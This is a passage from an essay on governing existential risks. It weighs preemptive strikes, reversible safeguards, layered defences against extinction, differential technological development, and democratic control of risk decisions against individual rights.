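A preemptive strike kills people, and no emergency suspends the right to life. Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Some historians think the attack led Iraq to pursue a bomb more seriously and in secret. If they are right, the strike worked against its own purpose and so failed the test of necessity.

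In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a new law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The judges objected that the state would be using innocent passengers as mere means of saving others. They left open what the state might ask of people if an attack threatened to destroy the whole political community, so the ruling doesn't settle what it might ask of them to counter an existential risk.

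Yudkowsky's treaty would make a strike easier to justify, because the target state would know the rule and could comply. A warning would also give staff time to leave a data centre, and the government could rebuild it afterwards. A warning would be much less useful for a laboratory full of deadly viruses, because bombing it might release them.

### Keeping safeguards reversible

The economists' argument for keeping options open applies to precautions as well as to dangers. If officials are unsure whether a restriction works, they should prefer one that they can withdraw when they learn more. Legislatures often use a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless they renew it. But the clause achieves little if the same majority can remove it. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act had sunset clauses, and in 2006 Congress made most of those powers permanent.

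Requiring two independent bodies to renew a law is safer for liberty, but it makes the law more likely to lapse while people still need it. If each body has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly renewing a power that is no longer needed, both will do so only 9 per cent of the time. However, if each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dropping a protection that people still need, the protection will lapse by mistake almost 10 per cent of the time. A single mistaken lapse could be fatal if the law bans releasing deadly viruses.

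Rules and powers may need different treatment. A ban on dangerous conduct can stay in force until someone repeals it, because it places no burden on people who were never going to make a virus. Powers to search, record and detain intrude on innocent people, so they should lapse unless a body independent of the police renews them, and the police should have to delete what they have collected.

### Several layers of defence

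How much a government has to intrude also depends on what else stands between a mistake and extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from becoming global, and resilience, which lets some people survive and recover. Let *c* be the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. The chance of extinction is

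p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of the three halves the total. Suppose that, for an engineered virus, *c* is 20 per cent, *g* is 50 per cent and *e* is 10 per cent over some period, so *p* is 1 per cent. A government wants to reduce this to an eighth. It could rely on prevention alone and cut *c* to 2.5 per cent, which might require watching everyone. Or it could halve each factor, with licences for laboratories, stocks of masks and vaccines, and food reserves in isolated places:

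0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00125, or 0.125 per cent.

The result is the same, and hardly anyone has to give up privacy. So under the necessity test, a government that has neglected vaccines and food stores cannot claim that it needs universal surveillance.

Surveillance also mainly targets what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call malicious risks, in which a small group wants to do widespread damage. It helps much less against accidents, wars between states, or harms that nobody has noticed yet. Masks and food stores help against a virus whether a terrorist released it or it escaped from a laboratory by accident.

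Extinction is equally unlikely under both plans, but individuals are safer under the prevention-only plan. The chance of a global catastrophe is 1.25 per cent (0.025 × 0.5) under that plan and 2.5 per cent under the layered plan, so the layered plan leaves each person more likely to die in a disaster that humanity survives. A food store on a remote island does not protect the right to life of someone in Lagos. Anyone who bases prevention on individual rights should therefore give more weight to prevention and response than someone who cares only about the survival of the species.

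Strengthening one layer can weaken another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that restricting traffic in a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. Some layers are also weak against particular dangers. For large asteroids, they recommend spending on detection, deflection and food supplies, because there may be little anyone can do to keep the disaster local after a strike.

*No Place to Hide*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found that no place is resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range but would still need trade and cooperation. Food self-sufficiency, decentralisation, democratic government and low inequality were among the features that helped. If this is right, some of the institutions that protect rights also help people survive, although, according to the study, resilience factors often conflict.

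### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, could reduce the need for coercion further. Suppose that amateurs will be able to make a deadly virus in 2040, and that a reliable defence will be ready in 2045. If the chance of disaster is 2 per cent in each unprotected year, the chance over the five years is

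1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If more funding brings the defence forward to 2042, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Delaying the virus technology by three years would have the same effect. But the two plans affect rights very differently. Delay means telling researchers to stop, while faster work on vaccines and sensors costs taxpayers money but forbids nothing. Governments should therefore usually try speeding up the defence before they slow down anyone's research.

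Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can carry out this plan, because nobody can reliably tell decades ahead which inventions will be dangerous. They also see no reason to think that adjusting the speed of many connected technologies is easier than banning some of them. They cite the ban on military weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention that prohibited such methods seems to have curtailed further research.

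Governments have dismissed bans too quickly. But a ban, like funding, requires someone to predict which technology is dangerous, and it imposes more on people if the prediction is wrong. This uncertainty is a better argument for starting with protections whose use is already clear, such as masks, ventilation and tests for new diseases. It is also a serious objection to speeding up anything that could serve as a weapon, because withdrawing a grant doesn't undo a discovery.

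### Who should decide

All these choices involve judgements about how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden of reducing it. Cremer and Kemp want to put these choices under democratic control. Experts could still make proposals, but citizens' assemblies would discuss them and a wider public would have to approve them.

One of their reasons is that everyone has a stake in humanity's future, so excluding anyone from decisions about it needs a strong justification. They also think voters would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a glorious future, since they might be among the billion.

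Their remaining reason is that large and varied groups make better decisions. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group whose members are individually better. An older result, due to the Marquis de Condorcet, shows that adding people to a majority vote helps correct scattered mistakes but makes shared ones worse. If each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

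Critics of democratic control think voters' neglect of rare dangers is this kind of shared mistake. Cremer and Kemp reply that the public is often more cautious than its government. In surveys, the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and many experts complain that citizens worry too much about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

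That reply shows that voters care about danger, but not that they worry about the right dangers. A new laboratory technique is less familiar to them than nuclear weapons or power stations. Citizens' assemblies are a better answer, because their members, unlike ordinary voters, have the time and a good reason to study the question. Cremer and Kemp report that people often become more concerned and more willing to act when they deliberate in this way.

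Even a well-informed assembly represents only the people who can take part. The citizens of a rich country might vote for a profitable experiment that puts everyone else at risk, and a worldwide majority might vote to confine a small religious minority. A safeguard must therefore have democratic approval as well as pass the other tests. People outside the majority still need a court where they can ask whether a milder measure would have been enough.
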